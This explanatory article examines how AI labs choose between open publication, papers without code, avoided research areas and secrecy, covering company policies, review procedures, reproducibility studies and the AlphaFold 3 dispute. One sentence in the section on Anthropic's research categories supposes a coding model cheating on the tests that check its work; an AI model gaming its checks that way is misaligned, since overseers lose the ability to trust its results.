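# How AI labs decide what research to release: papers without code, avoided research areas and full secrecy

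## What a lab can release and what it can hold back

An AI lab is an organisation, usually a company, that builds AI systems and does research on them. Its researchers discover things other people want to know, such as a better way to train a system or a proof of an old conjecture. Some of these findings are worth money to competitors, and some could help people do harm. Labs therefore decide, case by case or by general policy, what to release. A lab can publish a paper without the code, stay out of certain research areas, or work in secret.

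A piece of AI research has several parts, and a lab can release some of them and keep the rest, so deciding what to release involves more than choosing whether to publish.

### The parts of a result

In an invented example, a lab finds a way to train a language model at a fifth of the usual cost. During training, a program feeds the model huge quantities of text and adjusts its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, so that it predicts the text better. The lab's method skips passages the model can already predict and uses the computing power on the rest.

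The least the lab can release is the fact that training at a fifth of the cost is possible. Nobody can build anything from that fact alone, but an outsider who reads it knows there is a method to find and can ask for money to look for it. Partnership on AI, an organisation that brings companies and outside experts together on such questions, warns that in some cases merely announcing a new capability could be dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic made a real announcement of this kind in December 2026, when they said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. But they also said that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which narrows the search for anyone trying to find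 them.

The lab can next release the general idea, which is to skip passages the model already predicts. A competent team could start on that the same afternoon, but it would have to work out how to score each passage, how often to rescore it and how much to skip, and it would waste some expensive training runs in the process. The detailed method supplies those answers, so a skilled team with enough computers can try to reproduce the published result independently.

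Code saves the team most of that labour. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a standard for judging how complete a release is, includes under code the programs for constructing the model, training it, selecting hyperparameters (settings that engineers fix before training), saving the half-trained model at intervals, testing it and fine-tuning it later. It also recommends releasing the training logs. Papers tend to leave such things out, and a small unreported setting can decide whether a method works. A lab can also release some of its code and withhold the rest. Partnership on AI points out that a program that trains a model on a single GPU, the kind of chip used for this work, has much less potential for misuse than one that scales easily to hundreds. Our invented lab could release the small version, so that outsiders could check the idea cheaply without getting the code to exploit it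 at scale.

Access to the training data lets outsiders look for errors and bias, or train their own models. Solaiman (2023) notes in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that nobody can replicate a model exactly without its entire original training data, even if they have all the other components needed.

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run, study and alter the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) stresses that users can remove the safeguards from such a model far more easily than from a closed one, and that a developer cannot recall weights after releasing them. But weights do not reveal the training method, so someone who had the weights of the cheaply trained model would still not know how the lab kept the cost down. For this reason, the report distinguishes "open-weight" from "open source". Meta's Llama models, for instance, come with the code for running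 them but not the code for training them.

Under hosted access, the model stays on the developer's servers, and outsiders send it questions through a web page or an API, an interface that other programs can use. Outsiders can test how the model behaves, and the developer can watch what they do, limit how much they ask and cut them off. Some information still gets out. Solaiman records that people used a testing tool from the research collective EleutherAI to work out the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models through the API.

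The last thing a lab can release is a finished tool, which does the job for someone with no skill. Here, that would be a service where a customer uploads text and gets back a trained model.

These parts matter to different people. An information hazard is a risk from true information reaching people who could do harm with it. *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) sorts these hazards by who gains from them. An *attention hazard* points malicious people towards an idea that had not occurred to them, and the bare fact can be enough to do this. A *data hazard*, such as a release of code or a trained model, helps people who have some technical ability but no first-rate researchers. A *product hazard* is software that almost anyone can use, including people who only want to cause trouble for fun. The paper illustrates the difference with synthetic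 photographs of faces. Researchers could make fairly good ones for well over a year before websites started producing them for any visitor, and the pictures became an easy supply for fake accounts only after those websites appeared.

The parts can be ranked only roughly from closed to open. A lab can release the weights without the method, which serves people who want to use a model, or the method without the weights, which serves people who want to build one. Neither release includes the other. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) argues that the benefits and risks of a downloadable model depend on which combination of components its developer makes public.

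### Content, timing and distribution

Ovadya and Whittlestone set out three choices for a lab: what to release (content), when (timing) and to whom (distribution).

Our lab could publish its training method at once or impose an embargo, a fixed delay between finishing a paper and being allowed to publish it. It could also review every two months whether to publish, wait for an event such as a rival publishing the same method, or release weaker versions before stronger ones. Researchers may lose credit for their work if publication is delayed. Partnership on AI suggests protecting that credit by publishing a cryptographic hash of the paper, a short string computed from the text. The hash reveals nothing of the text but can later prove that the paper existed on the date the hash was published.

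A lab can release work to everyone or to only a few people. To limit access, it can judge requests one at a time, give audited people standing clearance, or share within a community of research groups that trust one another. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI announced a broad release of its model Astra but at first limited the strongest cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers. In October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies much of particle physics, but it withheld the 1,147-page proof from the public and let a committee of five physicists decide what to do with it, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The committee wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing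 it, and until then the public had to rely on the company's claim.

Limits on distribution depend on the people with access following them. Solaiman calls gated downloads an unreliable technical barrier because a recipient can send the files on, though she thinks the gate still makes sharing harder. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

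Some proposals combine the three choices into a single scale. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) has four levels: full public release; public release with the dangerous details removed and the reason logged; sharing with vetted researchers who can repeat the work; and delayed release, with the lab immediately registering the restriction and the reason for it. The scale is convenient, but a lab might well want two of these restrictions together, because redaction changes what is released, vetting changes who receives it and delay changes when. The duty to register a restriction is more useful than the scale, because outsiders then at least know that something was withheld.

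### Three strategies

*Paper-only release* means publishing a written account of a result while withholding code, data or trained weights. *Full secrecy* means keeping results, methods and sometimes a project's existence inside the organisation. A *restricted domain* is a research area that a lab avoids, or works in only under special limits, because the results could do harm. In the invented example, the lab might never start the project because it fears that cheap training would put strong models within reach of fraudsters.

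| Strategy | Content | Timing | Distribution | What outsiders get of the cheaper training method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper-only release | The fact, the idea and more or less of the method | At once or after an embargo | Usually everyone | A description to rebuild from, with their own code and data |
| Full secrecy | Nothing | No date, unless someone decides otherwise | Staff, or a few of them | At most hints, such as a fall in the lab's prices |
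| Restricted domain | No results, or only those that the special limits allow | The decision comes before the research | Nobody, the lab included, or a small approved team | Nothing from this lab, except perhaps its stated policy |

Paper-only release and full secrecy differ only in how much a lab withholds. A lab can leave the settings out of a paper, then the method, then the idea, until only an announcement remains, like the one about cryptography. If it withholds the announcement too, the work is secret. In the most secretive case Solaiman describes, only a select group within the developer knows that a fully trained system exists.

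Avoiding a research area limits what a lab studies, whereas publishing papers without code and keeping full secrecy limit what it discloses. A lab could avoid one area and publish everything else with code and data, and a fully secret lab could study whatever it liked. Secrets can leak or be stolen, which is not a risk for research that nobody has done, but another lab may do that research and gain an edge. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this the defector problem.

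Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, suggest that openness might suffer less if researchers assessed risks before starting a project, as medical researchers do when they submit proposals to a review board. They also acknowledge that this is difficult because much AI research produces general abilities that serve many purposes. For example, cheaper training would help both a hospital and a fraudster, and no review at the outset could separate the two uses.

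One lab can follow all three strategies at once. Ours might publish a paper on skipping predictable text, refuse to train models on the genetics of dangerous viruses, and tell nobody about a follow-up that halves the cost again. Real labs mix the strategies in much the same way. Anthropic told Albergotti (2024), in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That’s a problem for innovation*, that it was committed to publishing all its safety research but held back findings about capabilities for competitive reasons. Its choices have differed even within cryptography. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of the cipher AES, neither of which affected systems in use. The joint announcement less than five months later left out the methods.

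### From open publication to withholding

In the 2010s technology companies hired academics with high pay and a promise that they could go on publishing. Universities and competitors benefited from the results. Google's 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need*, for example, described the transformer, the design on which OpenAI then built its GPT models. But Whittlestone and Ovadya observed in 2019 that few labs always published systems that others could run, and that they often left out the models, data and source code needed for a straightforward replication, frequently for practical or commercial reasons. Paper-only release was thus already common when safety became a prominent argument for withholding research around the end of the decade. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, began keeping its research private by default in 2018, and OpenAI at first withheld the full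 version of its language model GPT-2 in 2019.

Solaiman, who charted releases from 2018 to 2022, found that closed and limited access to language models became more common after GPT-2, especially for powerful models from large companies. The success of ChatGPT, released in late 2022, raised the commercial stakes. Albergotti reported that leading firms began asking employees to keep their achievements secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers. Google DeepMind later embargoed some of its papers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the most capable systems were also the least transparent. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford’s 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps*, the Index counted 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 as released without their training code. But labs still publish papers. The Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math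 Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* described how OpenAI put more than 700 mathematical papers online in October 2026, all from an internal model.

### Openness against prudence

The *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) supports both openness and restriction. Citizens, experts, officials and companies helped to draw up its ten ethical principles. The principle of democratic participation says that AI research "should remain open and accessible to all". The principle of prudence advises restricting public access to an algorithm when misuse is highly probable and would endanger public health or safety. No principle ranks above another, and each limits the others. The natural reading is that openness is the rule and that restriction requires both danger and a high probability of misuse.

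The second condition is hard to apply because our lab would have to estimate how likely someone is to misuse cheaper training before anyone has had the chance. The Declaration is firmer on distribution. It requires that public authorities always have access to the code of algorithms, including private ones, for verification, so it would not support a lab that hid a method from regulators as well as the public. The prudence principle also makes no exception for commercial advantage, and Partnership on AI describes the obvious abuse, in which a company protects its intellectual property and claims to be acting responsibly.

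Whether a restriction is worth having depends on its effects on scrutiny, impact and safety. Scrutiny is outsiders' ability to check a result and find its faults. Impact is how far the result changes what other people, including rival labs, build. Safety here means whether holding something back prevents harmful use or at least delays it. If our lab released everything, any group with the computing power could test the claimed saving, and both universities and fraudsters could train models that they cannot afford now.

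Withholding too much is easier to correct than releasing too much. A lab that withholds its method this year can publish it next year, but it cannot take back code it has published. Ovadya and Whittlestone speak of an "access ratchet", because wider access to a technology generally cannot be undone. That favours caution when the danger is serious, but if the fivefold saving came from a bug in the lab's own test, nobody outside the lab could find it while the method stayed secret.

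## Why labs publish and how they decide what to withhold

Companies have published scientific research for decades even though their rivals can read it. Rotolo, Camerani and colleagues (2022) reviewed 164 studies of the practice and identified five incentives. Firms publish to access outside knowledge and resources, attract and keep researchers, support their patent and secrecy strategy, build a reputation, and help bring products to market.

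### What a company gains by publishing

Researchers are probably the main reason AI labs publish. Many of them came from universities, where careers depend on papers, and someone who spends three years on secret work has little to show the next employer. Limits on publishing contributed to some departures from Google DeepMind, Google's main AI lab, according to Berkowitz's *Shifting Tides*, a summary of Financial Times reporting.

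Papers also help a company convince outsiders. An article from the business school IESE, on research by Stefano Baruffaldi, Markus Simeth and David Wehrheim, explains that press releases are promotional and that readers without technical knowledge can hardly verify them. Earnings forecasts reveal little about a company that has no product yet. A paper in a scientific journal gives investors firmer evidence. This incentive should weaken once a company has paying customers, since revenue is better evidence than any paper. In early 2024 Albergotti asked the chief executive of a major AI company whether it planned to publish its discoveries, and the executive "looked at me like I was crazy".

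Outsiders may also improve on ideas they learn about, though the company that had the idea does not always profit. Albergotti describes how IBM conceived RISC, a simplified design for computer processors, in 1975 and set it aside because it served no business purpose. Researchers at Berkeley found out about it five years later and spent years developing it with government money. Practically every smartphone now runs on a processor of this kind, but IBM has not obviously gained more from it than anyone else.

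The first group to publish a result also gets the credit for it. A dated publication can stop anyone else from patenting the same idea later, so a company that wants to remain free to use a method without patenting it has a reason to publish it.

### What it gains by withholding

If the hypothetical lab with the cheap training method keeps it secret, it can train five models for what a competitor pays to train one. It starts to lose this advantage once the competitor reads about the method. Protecting this kind of advantage is most of the commercial case for withholding research, and the case grows stronger as models earn more money.

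Publishing can also expose a company to lawsuits. A paper that describes training data in detail may show that the company copied copyrighted work. FOX Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* gave copyright liability as a possible reason companies began disclosing less in 2023. A paper can embarrass the company too, for example by showing that a competitor's product works better.

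Another reason to withhold research is that it could harm other people. Someone might misuse a particular result, or the result might help the whole field reach dangerous systems sooner. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2023 that the company had been wrong to share its research as widely as it once did. FOX Business quoted him as saying that AI would at some point become "extremely, unbelievably potent", so open release "just does not make sense".

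Some research goes unpublished for more mundane reasons. An OpenAI employee wrote in the forum post *Announcing* that the company's alignment team, which works on making AI systems do what people intend, had more safety research than the employee had expected. Much of it was too short or too informal for the main company blog, and the team had nowhere else to publish it. OpenAI then opened a separate blog, and in its first post, *Hello World*, the team promised work that "otherwise wouldn't have been published". Before that, an outsider might well have suspected that the team was withholding this work as a strategy.

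### How a paper gets through review

Google's procedures are the best documented, because its employees described them to reporters in 2020, 2023 and 2025. Google already had a standard review in which colleagues checked papers for problems such as disclosed trade secrets. In 2020 it added a "sensitive topics" review, which Dave and Dastin revealed in Reuters that December. Internal web pages asked researchers to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before starting work on certain topics, including face analysis, sentiment analysis, and sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation.

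The full list had dozens of entries. Some concern technology that can clearly harm people. Others, such as the oil industry, telecoms, home security and bias in Google's own services, look more like subjects where a paper could damage the company. Google explained the list to staff by warning that "seemingly inoffensive projects raise ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues", which covers both kinds.

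Reviewers could then ask for changes to the draft. One group of researchers exchanged more than 100 emails with them over a paper showing that AI can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from its training material. The researchers removed the draft's discussion of how this might break copyright or European privacy law but kept the finding, and Google published the paper. Managers sometimes intervened even later. One told researchers who had nearly finished a paper to "take great care to strike a positive tone". Four staff researchers told Reuters that Google was starting to interfere with studies of harm. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, said that the company was working on its review process because too many checks "can become cumbersome".

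In February 2023, three months after the launch of ChatGPT, Dean changed the rule for publishing research. According to a Washington Post report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*, he told staff that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers, and that Google would now share papers only after it had turned the work into products. His department had published nearly 500 studies since 2019, and until then he had run it much like a university. The 2020 review was mostly about what a paper might do to Google's reputation or legal position. Under the 2023 rule, a harmless and flattering paper could also be held back until the product teams had used the work, and the rule as reported set no deadline, even for work that never became a product.

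Google merged its two main AI groups into Google DeepMind later in 2023. In April 2025 the Financial Times described DeepMind's publication rules after speaking to seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Researchers now had to persuade several people that a paper was worth publishing. Managers could hold a paper for six months if it was about generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, and they considered it "strategic". Three former scientists said the company was reluctant to release work that would help competitors or show weaknesses in its Gemini models, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025).

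Some papers were never published. Berkowitz mentions one that compared Gemini unfavourably with OpenAI's GPT-4. DeepMind also reportedly blocked a paper that revealed vulnerabilities in ChatGPT, perhaps because it did not want to look combative. The company answered that it follows responsible disclosure, which means giving a product's maker time to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it. That is a good reason to delay a paper, but it would not explain a permanent block. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes a current researcher who told the Financial Times, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use ...".

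DeepMind defended the rules by saying that they let researchers know early which work they can publish, so nobody wastes effort on a paper that will not be released, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year. The first argument has some force, because a refusal at the start wastes much less of a researcher's time than a refusal after a year of writing. But researchers whose careers depend on publishing may avoid subjects they know they cannot publish on, so the rules may also affect what research gets done.

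A lab could publish hundreds of papers a year and still withhold the ten its competitors most want, so a high paper count is weak evidence of openness. Daniel Zhang of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence told Albergotti in 2024 that big technology companies still published a lot of AI papers, but that these had become less likely to reveal how the most advanced models work. DeepMind's reported embargo concerned generative AI, and some critics assume broader restrictions than the reporting supports. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, the chief executive of the start-up Iris.ai, told The Next Web that she could hardly imagine DeepMind releasing something like AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, so readily under the new rules, but it is not clear that the embargo would have applied to AlphaFold.

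Employment contracts can keep the review secret. In October 2026 a researcher who had resigned from DeepMind published a clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. By his account, it forbade criticism of Google forever. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag* reported that a Google executive then told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave, and that Google dropped the lifelong part from contracts for new hires. Existing contracts did not change. British law voids any such term where it would prevent legally protected whistleblowing, but a scientist who only thinks that the company blocked a good paper for a bad reason may not be protected.

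### What labs have put in writing

OpenAI and Anthropic have published brief statements about what research they share, and neither has updated its main statement for years.

OpenAI addresses publication in its Charter, which dates from 2018 and was still on its website in June 2026. OpenAI says there that it publishes most of its AI research but expects "safety and security concerns" to reduce this in future, while sharing research on safety, policy and standards becomes more important. The passage does not explicitly single out research that makes models more capable. It also does not give a procedure, name anyone who decides, or list competition among the reasons for publishing less.

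Later statements have filled in only parts of this. In *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), OpenAI committed to sharing alignment research openly "when it's safe to do so", because it wanted every developer of very advanced AI to use the best techniques available. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), set out five principles for the company. They cover matters such as wide access to AI and resilience against its risks, but none deals with publishing research.

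Competition does appear in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how AI is speeding up the company's own research. OpenAI promised to remain open about its progress towards automated AI research "while balancing the need to protect security and proprietary information". In the same report, it disclosed that by mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI coding agents a day, and it described how it measured this. It did not publish the model improvements that the researchers and agents had been working on.

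Anthropic draws a clearer line in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which was still online in July 2026 and divides the company's research into three kinds. Capabilities research makes AI systems better at tasks in general. Work on "alignment capabilities" develops methods for training models to be more helpful, honest and harmless, and "alignment science" tests whether those methods work. Anthropic says it generally does not publish capabilities research "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". Its definition of capabilities research explicitly includes work that makes language models more efficient, so under this policy the invented lab would generally not publish its cheaper training method.

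The line is hard to apply to research that improves both a model's behavior and its commercial value. Anthropic gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. RLHF makes models better behaved and much easier to sell, and people in AI safety still argue about whether inventing it was safety research. Anthropic says it was. If an Anthropic team found a way to stop a coding model from cheating on the tests that check its work, the model would be both more honest and a better product, and the three categories would not determine whether the team should publish the method.

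Meta's position has changed more. Its research division, FAIR, gave away many of its results for over a decade, including PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building AI models. In July 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because of the risks of superintelligence (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*). The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* reports, citing six people familiar with the matter, that later that year FAIR's work had to pass a stricter internal review before release. It adds that LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had considered stepping down in September, partly over the appointment of another chief scientist.

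heise's *FAIR* reports that the review became stricter because other companies could benefit from FAIR's papers. A Meta spokesperson replied that "we have not prevented researchers from publishing". Both accounts can be true, since a review can delay and change papers without preventing their publication.

In August 2026 Zuckerberg again argued for open release, this time saying that control of superintelligence should not become too concentrated (Fortune, 2026). His argument is about models more than papers, but it is relevant to how far to trust the reasons companies give for their release policies.

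### Telling safety from commerce

Google was fairly open about its commercial reasons for withholding research. Dean spoke openly to his staff about OpenAI reading Google's papers, and DeepMind described its 2025 rules as a balance between advancing research and its strategic and competitive interests. Critics often suspect that labs use safety as a cover for protecting their business, but this suspicion matters more for companies that give safety as their reason.

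Anthropic's written reason for withholding capabilities research is safety, but the reason it gave Albergotti in 2024 was competition. Both reasons can be honest, because a method that speeds up the whole field also speeds up Anthropic's rivals, and withholding it serves both aims. Readers can't tell from the withholding alone which aim came first.

Withholding is better evidence of a safety motive when the company gives something up by doing it. Anthropic says it had trained the first version of Claude by spring 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to release Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. A company that cared only about its lead would hardly have waited. Still, the account is Anthropic's own, and it describes a young company with much less revenue at stake than it has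 now. OpenAI and Anthropic also seem to have had little commercial reason to withhold the attacks on cryptography in December 2026. The methods were not an obvious product, and publishing them would have made their discoverers famous, although the companies earned some of that credit just by announcing the attacks.

The content of withheld work can also help show why a lab withheld it. A finding that Gemini does worse than GPT-4 on some test can't help anyone build a weapon, and neither can most research on how AI affects jobs. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* describes a staff complaint about limits on OpenAI's economic research, to which a spokesperson answered that the team does rigorous work and helps the public understand AI's effects. If the complaint is right, the motive for those limits cannot have been to protect people from misuse.

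A fixed six-month embargo is better explained by a commercial motive than by a fear of misuse. Six months is a useful lead in this business, but instructions for making something dangerous are usually just as dangerous six months later. A delay does reduce the danger when the research reveals a flaw that someone can fix in the meantime.

A lab may withhold a method to protect its commercial lead or to prevent misuse, and what it does after rivals catch up can suggest which motive mattered more. If a competitor has published the same method, the lab has no lead and little secrecy left to protect, so both motives would let it publish. If competitors have found the method privately, the commercial reason for secrecy has mostly gone, but criminals still cannot read the method anywhere. A lab that publishes at that point was probably protecting its lead, while one that keeps withholding has a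 better claim to be worried about misuse. Outsiders can rarely tell the two situations apart, because they seldom know what rival labs have privately found.

Sharing withheld work with regulators is weak evidence that a lab is withholding it for safety. A lab that considers a method dangerous should want officials to know so they can prepare, but a lab that only wants to keep its lead also loses little by telling them in confidence, because regulators are not competitors. A refusal would therefore suggest mainly that the company is hiding something, such as a fault or a legal problem, or that it does not trust the government to keep secrets. In its *Public policy agenda*, OpenAI supports US state laws that emphasise public reporting on safety incidents and on tests for catastrophic risks. That counts in the company's favour, but such reports can leave out the training methods it keeps from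 competitors.

Changes of policy can also suggest whether safety or business drives a lab's decisions. Zuckerberg was cautious about open release in July 2025 but returned to it 13 months later, in August 2026. The dangers of advanced AI had not obviously shrunk in between, but Meta's position in the market had changed. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) suggests that the company may have been trying to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic. Safety could still be part of the explanation, because Meta kept its larger model, Muse Spark, proprietary. It used Muse Spark to train the new Glimmer models by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one. But a company protecting its business would also have reason to withhold the larger model.

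OpenAI has also changed its mind about a past danger. In *Our principles*, Altman called the company's early nervousness about releasing GPT-2 "a misplaced worry". Yet by 2024, according to Albergotti, OpenAI was releasing very little about its most advanced work. Greater caution could still be sincere, because its newer models are far more capable than GPT-2, but OpenAI can no longer justify it by pointing to its earlier fears about GPT-2.

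If a lab recorded why it withheld each paper and what event would end the restriction, its motives would be much easier to judge. That event might be the repair of a security flaw or, as under Google's 2023 rule, the launch of a product.

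## Papers without code

When a lab publishes a paper without the code, anyone who wants the system has to rebuild it from the paper's description. The harder it is to rebuild, the more protection withholding the code provides, but the harder it also is for outsiders to check whether the paper is right.

### Rebuilding a system from its description

Suppose a university group reads the invented lab's paper on cheaper training and wants the same saving. It first has to build the model's architecture, meaning its layers of calculation and how they connect, and write the procedure that scores each passage and skips the predictable ones. Papers usually cover these parts best, but with gaps. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) recalled why some of his attempts, over many years, to write his own versions of published methods had failed.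 Some authors described a step ambiguously or left it out. Others gave a formula for the program to minimise but not the derivatives it needs to do so, and when Raff worked these out himself, his results did not match theirs.

Authors may also describe something other than what they ran. In *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, Abid reports on a 2026 event where people used AI agents to check papers from ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. In one paper, the loss function, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, differed between the theory and the code. Anyone who carefully followed such a paper would build a different system from the one its authors ran.

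The group then needs data. It can download the lab's training text if that is public, but otherwise it has to assemble its own, and the differences may affect the result. Skipping predictable passages saves most when the text is repetitive, so a group with less repetitive text might save almost nothing even though the method works as described.

A single wrong hyperparameter, such as how often to rescore the passages, can spoil the results of a correct program. Raff succeeded more often when authors had stated their settings, but stated settings can be wrong too. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 100 papers from the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, another leading conference, and came across seven whose released model files gave a different setting from the paper.

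The group needs another training run to test each new setting, so its computing power limits how many wrong guesses it can make. It may not know how much computing power it will need. Salunkhe and colleagues could take an estimate directly from only 20 of the 100 papers they studied and had to work out estimates for the other 80.

Finally, the lab's researchers know things they never wrote down, perhaps because they seemed too obvious or too minor. Raff's emails give some idea of how much this knowledge helps others reproduce a paper. He emailed authors about 50 papers, and reproduced 22 of the 26 whose authors replied but only one of the 24 whose authors did not. Raff admits that a reply may have encouraged him to keep trying, and authors who answer strangers' questions may also write clearer papers, but the gap is still very large. A lab that withholds its code is also unlikely to answer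 emailed questions about its work.

### Checking a claim and building on it

The university group needs a more exact copy of the lab's method if it wants to check the lab's claim than if it just wants to train models more cheaply. If its version cuts the cost of training to a third, while the lab reported a fifth, the group has something very useful but has neither confirmed nor refuted the claim. The lab can always reply that the group chose the wrong settings, and nobody outside the lab can settle the argument without the code.

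Salunkhe and colleagues ran into this problem on a larger scale. In 76 of their 400 runs, an agent ran the right experiment but got a number too far from the published one. They could not tell whether the agent had made a mistake or the difference came from the hardware and the random numbers used in training. They would have needed people to repeat the experiments to find out which papers contained errors.

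A failed rebuild is therefore weak evidence against a paper, while a successful one is strong evidence in its favour. In one respect a successful rebuild is better evidence than rerunning the authors' code, which would repeat any bugs. Raff argues that a sound paper should be reproducible without the code, because a failure may mean that the paper explains the method badly, omits details or does not match the code. He avoided looking at the authors' code.

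But some errors are visible only in the code. Nobody could have found the mismatched loss functions by reading the paper alone. In mathematics, by contrast, readers can check a complete proof from its text, whatever model produced it. On the whole, withholding code hinders people checking a result more than people building on it, who can use a version that is good enough.

Publishing the code does not guarantee that others can reproduce a paper's results. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024) cites a study in which Arvan, Pina and Parde tried to reproduce eight language-processing papers with available code and data, and succeeded with two. Code can depend on old software, lack the script that produced a particular table, or contain bugs.

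### How often authors share code, and how often rebuilding works

Odd Erik Gundersen, a computer scientist in Norway, reported in 2018 that only 6% of 400 papers from two leading AI conferences came with code. Conferences soon began to push researchers to share more code. In 2019, NeurIPS introduced a code submission policy and a reproducibility checklist, along with a challenge in which the community tried to reproduce papers, according to *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020).

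Sharing is now much more common. Salunkhe and colleagues used an AI classifier to examine papers from NeurIPS 2025, and it could verify what the authors had released for 687 of them. Of these, 33% came with code, data and weights, 44% with code and data but no weights, and 13% without code. The rest either had no experiments or depended on something outsiders could not get. These figures depend on the classifier, since people audited only a pool of 200 candidates for the final test, and the sample differs from Gundersen's. Still, the rise from 6% to roughly three quarters is too large to be explained by how the papers were counted.

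Companies have not followed the trend toward releasing code for their most advanced commercial models, and most of the notable models of 2025 came out without their training code. Withholding code now goes against custom for academics, but most companies do it for their best models.

Raff's study is still the most detailed account of attempts to reproduce results from the paper alone. He tried to implement 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017 and succeeded with 162, or 63.5%. He counted a paper as reproduced if his own code confirmed at least three quarters of its claims. He was lenient about claims of speed, accepting a 300-fold improvement where the paper reported 700-fold.

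Raff then recorded 26 features of each paper and tested which were associated with successful reproduction. Readability had the strongest relationship. He measured it by how many times he had to read a paper before he thought he had implemented all of it, and he reproduced every paper that needed only one reading. This measure is partly circular, since a paper that is easy to implement will need fewer readings, but the result suggests that much of the difficulty lies in the writing. Papers with more equations per page were reproduced less often, and papers with a terse outline of the algorithm's steps were reproduced less often than papers with no outline. The year of publication made no difference.

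Whether the authors had released their code made no significant difference either. This means that papers with released code were not noticeably more or less complete than papers without it. Some authors may share code because they care about reproduction, and others may leave details out of the paper because readers can look them up in the code. The result doesn't mean that code is useless, because Raff never used it.

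Raff's 63.5% success rate probably overstates how often a competitor could reproduce a secretive lab's new method. He chose the papers himself, many of them for a software library he was writing. Some described popular methods that other people had already explained in lecture notes, which a new method would not have. His longest successful attempt took four and a half years, on and off, which is longer than a competitor would want to wait.

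### AlphaFold 3

The best-known recent dispute over a paper without code was about AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind model that predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including DNA and RNA. *Nature* published the paper in May 2024. DeepMind had released the code for the previous version, AlphaFold 2, but it offered AlphaFold 3 only through a website and only for non-commercial use.

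Biologists objected almost at once. Stephanie Wankowicz, a computational biologist at the University of California, San Francisco, said colleagues were emailing each other within an hour, according to Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News' *AlphaFold 3 angst limited accessibility stirs outcry from researchers*. "We can't test them. We can't reproduce them", she said of the paper's claims. More than 1,000 scientists eventually signed a letter of protest.

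Roland Dunbrack of the Fox Chase Cancer Center in Philadelphia, one of the letter's authors, had reviewed the paper for *Nature*. He asked for the code repeatedly during the review but never received it, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). The journal's policy, as quoted in the GGR Newsletter, a student publication, requires authors to make code promptly available to readers "without undue qualifications". According to the newsletter, the website's limit was ten predictions a day. That could be enough for a biologist studying one protein, but testing the model on 400 examples would take 40 days, and the predictions would not show how DeepMind trained it.

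DeepMind and *Nature* seem to have given different reasons for the decision. DeepMind said that the website struck the right balance between access for researchers and its commercial interests. Isomorphic Labs, a company spun off from DeepMind, was using AlphaFold 3 to look for new drugs. *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, an opinion piece from the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology, says that *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, appeared to suggest that the reasons were biosecurity and ethics, but that DeepMind never explicitly said so. The commercial explanation fits the facts better, because concern about biological weapons might justify keeping the code off the internet but would hardly justify keeping it from a single reviewer who had agreed to treat the paper as confidential.

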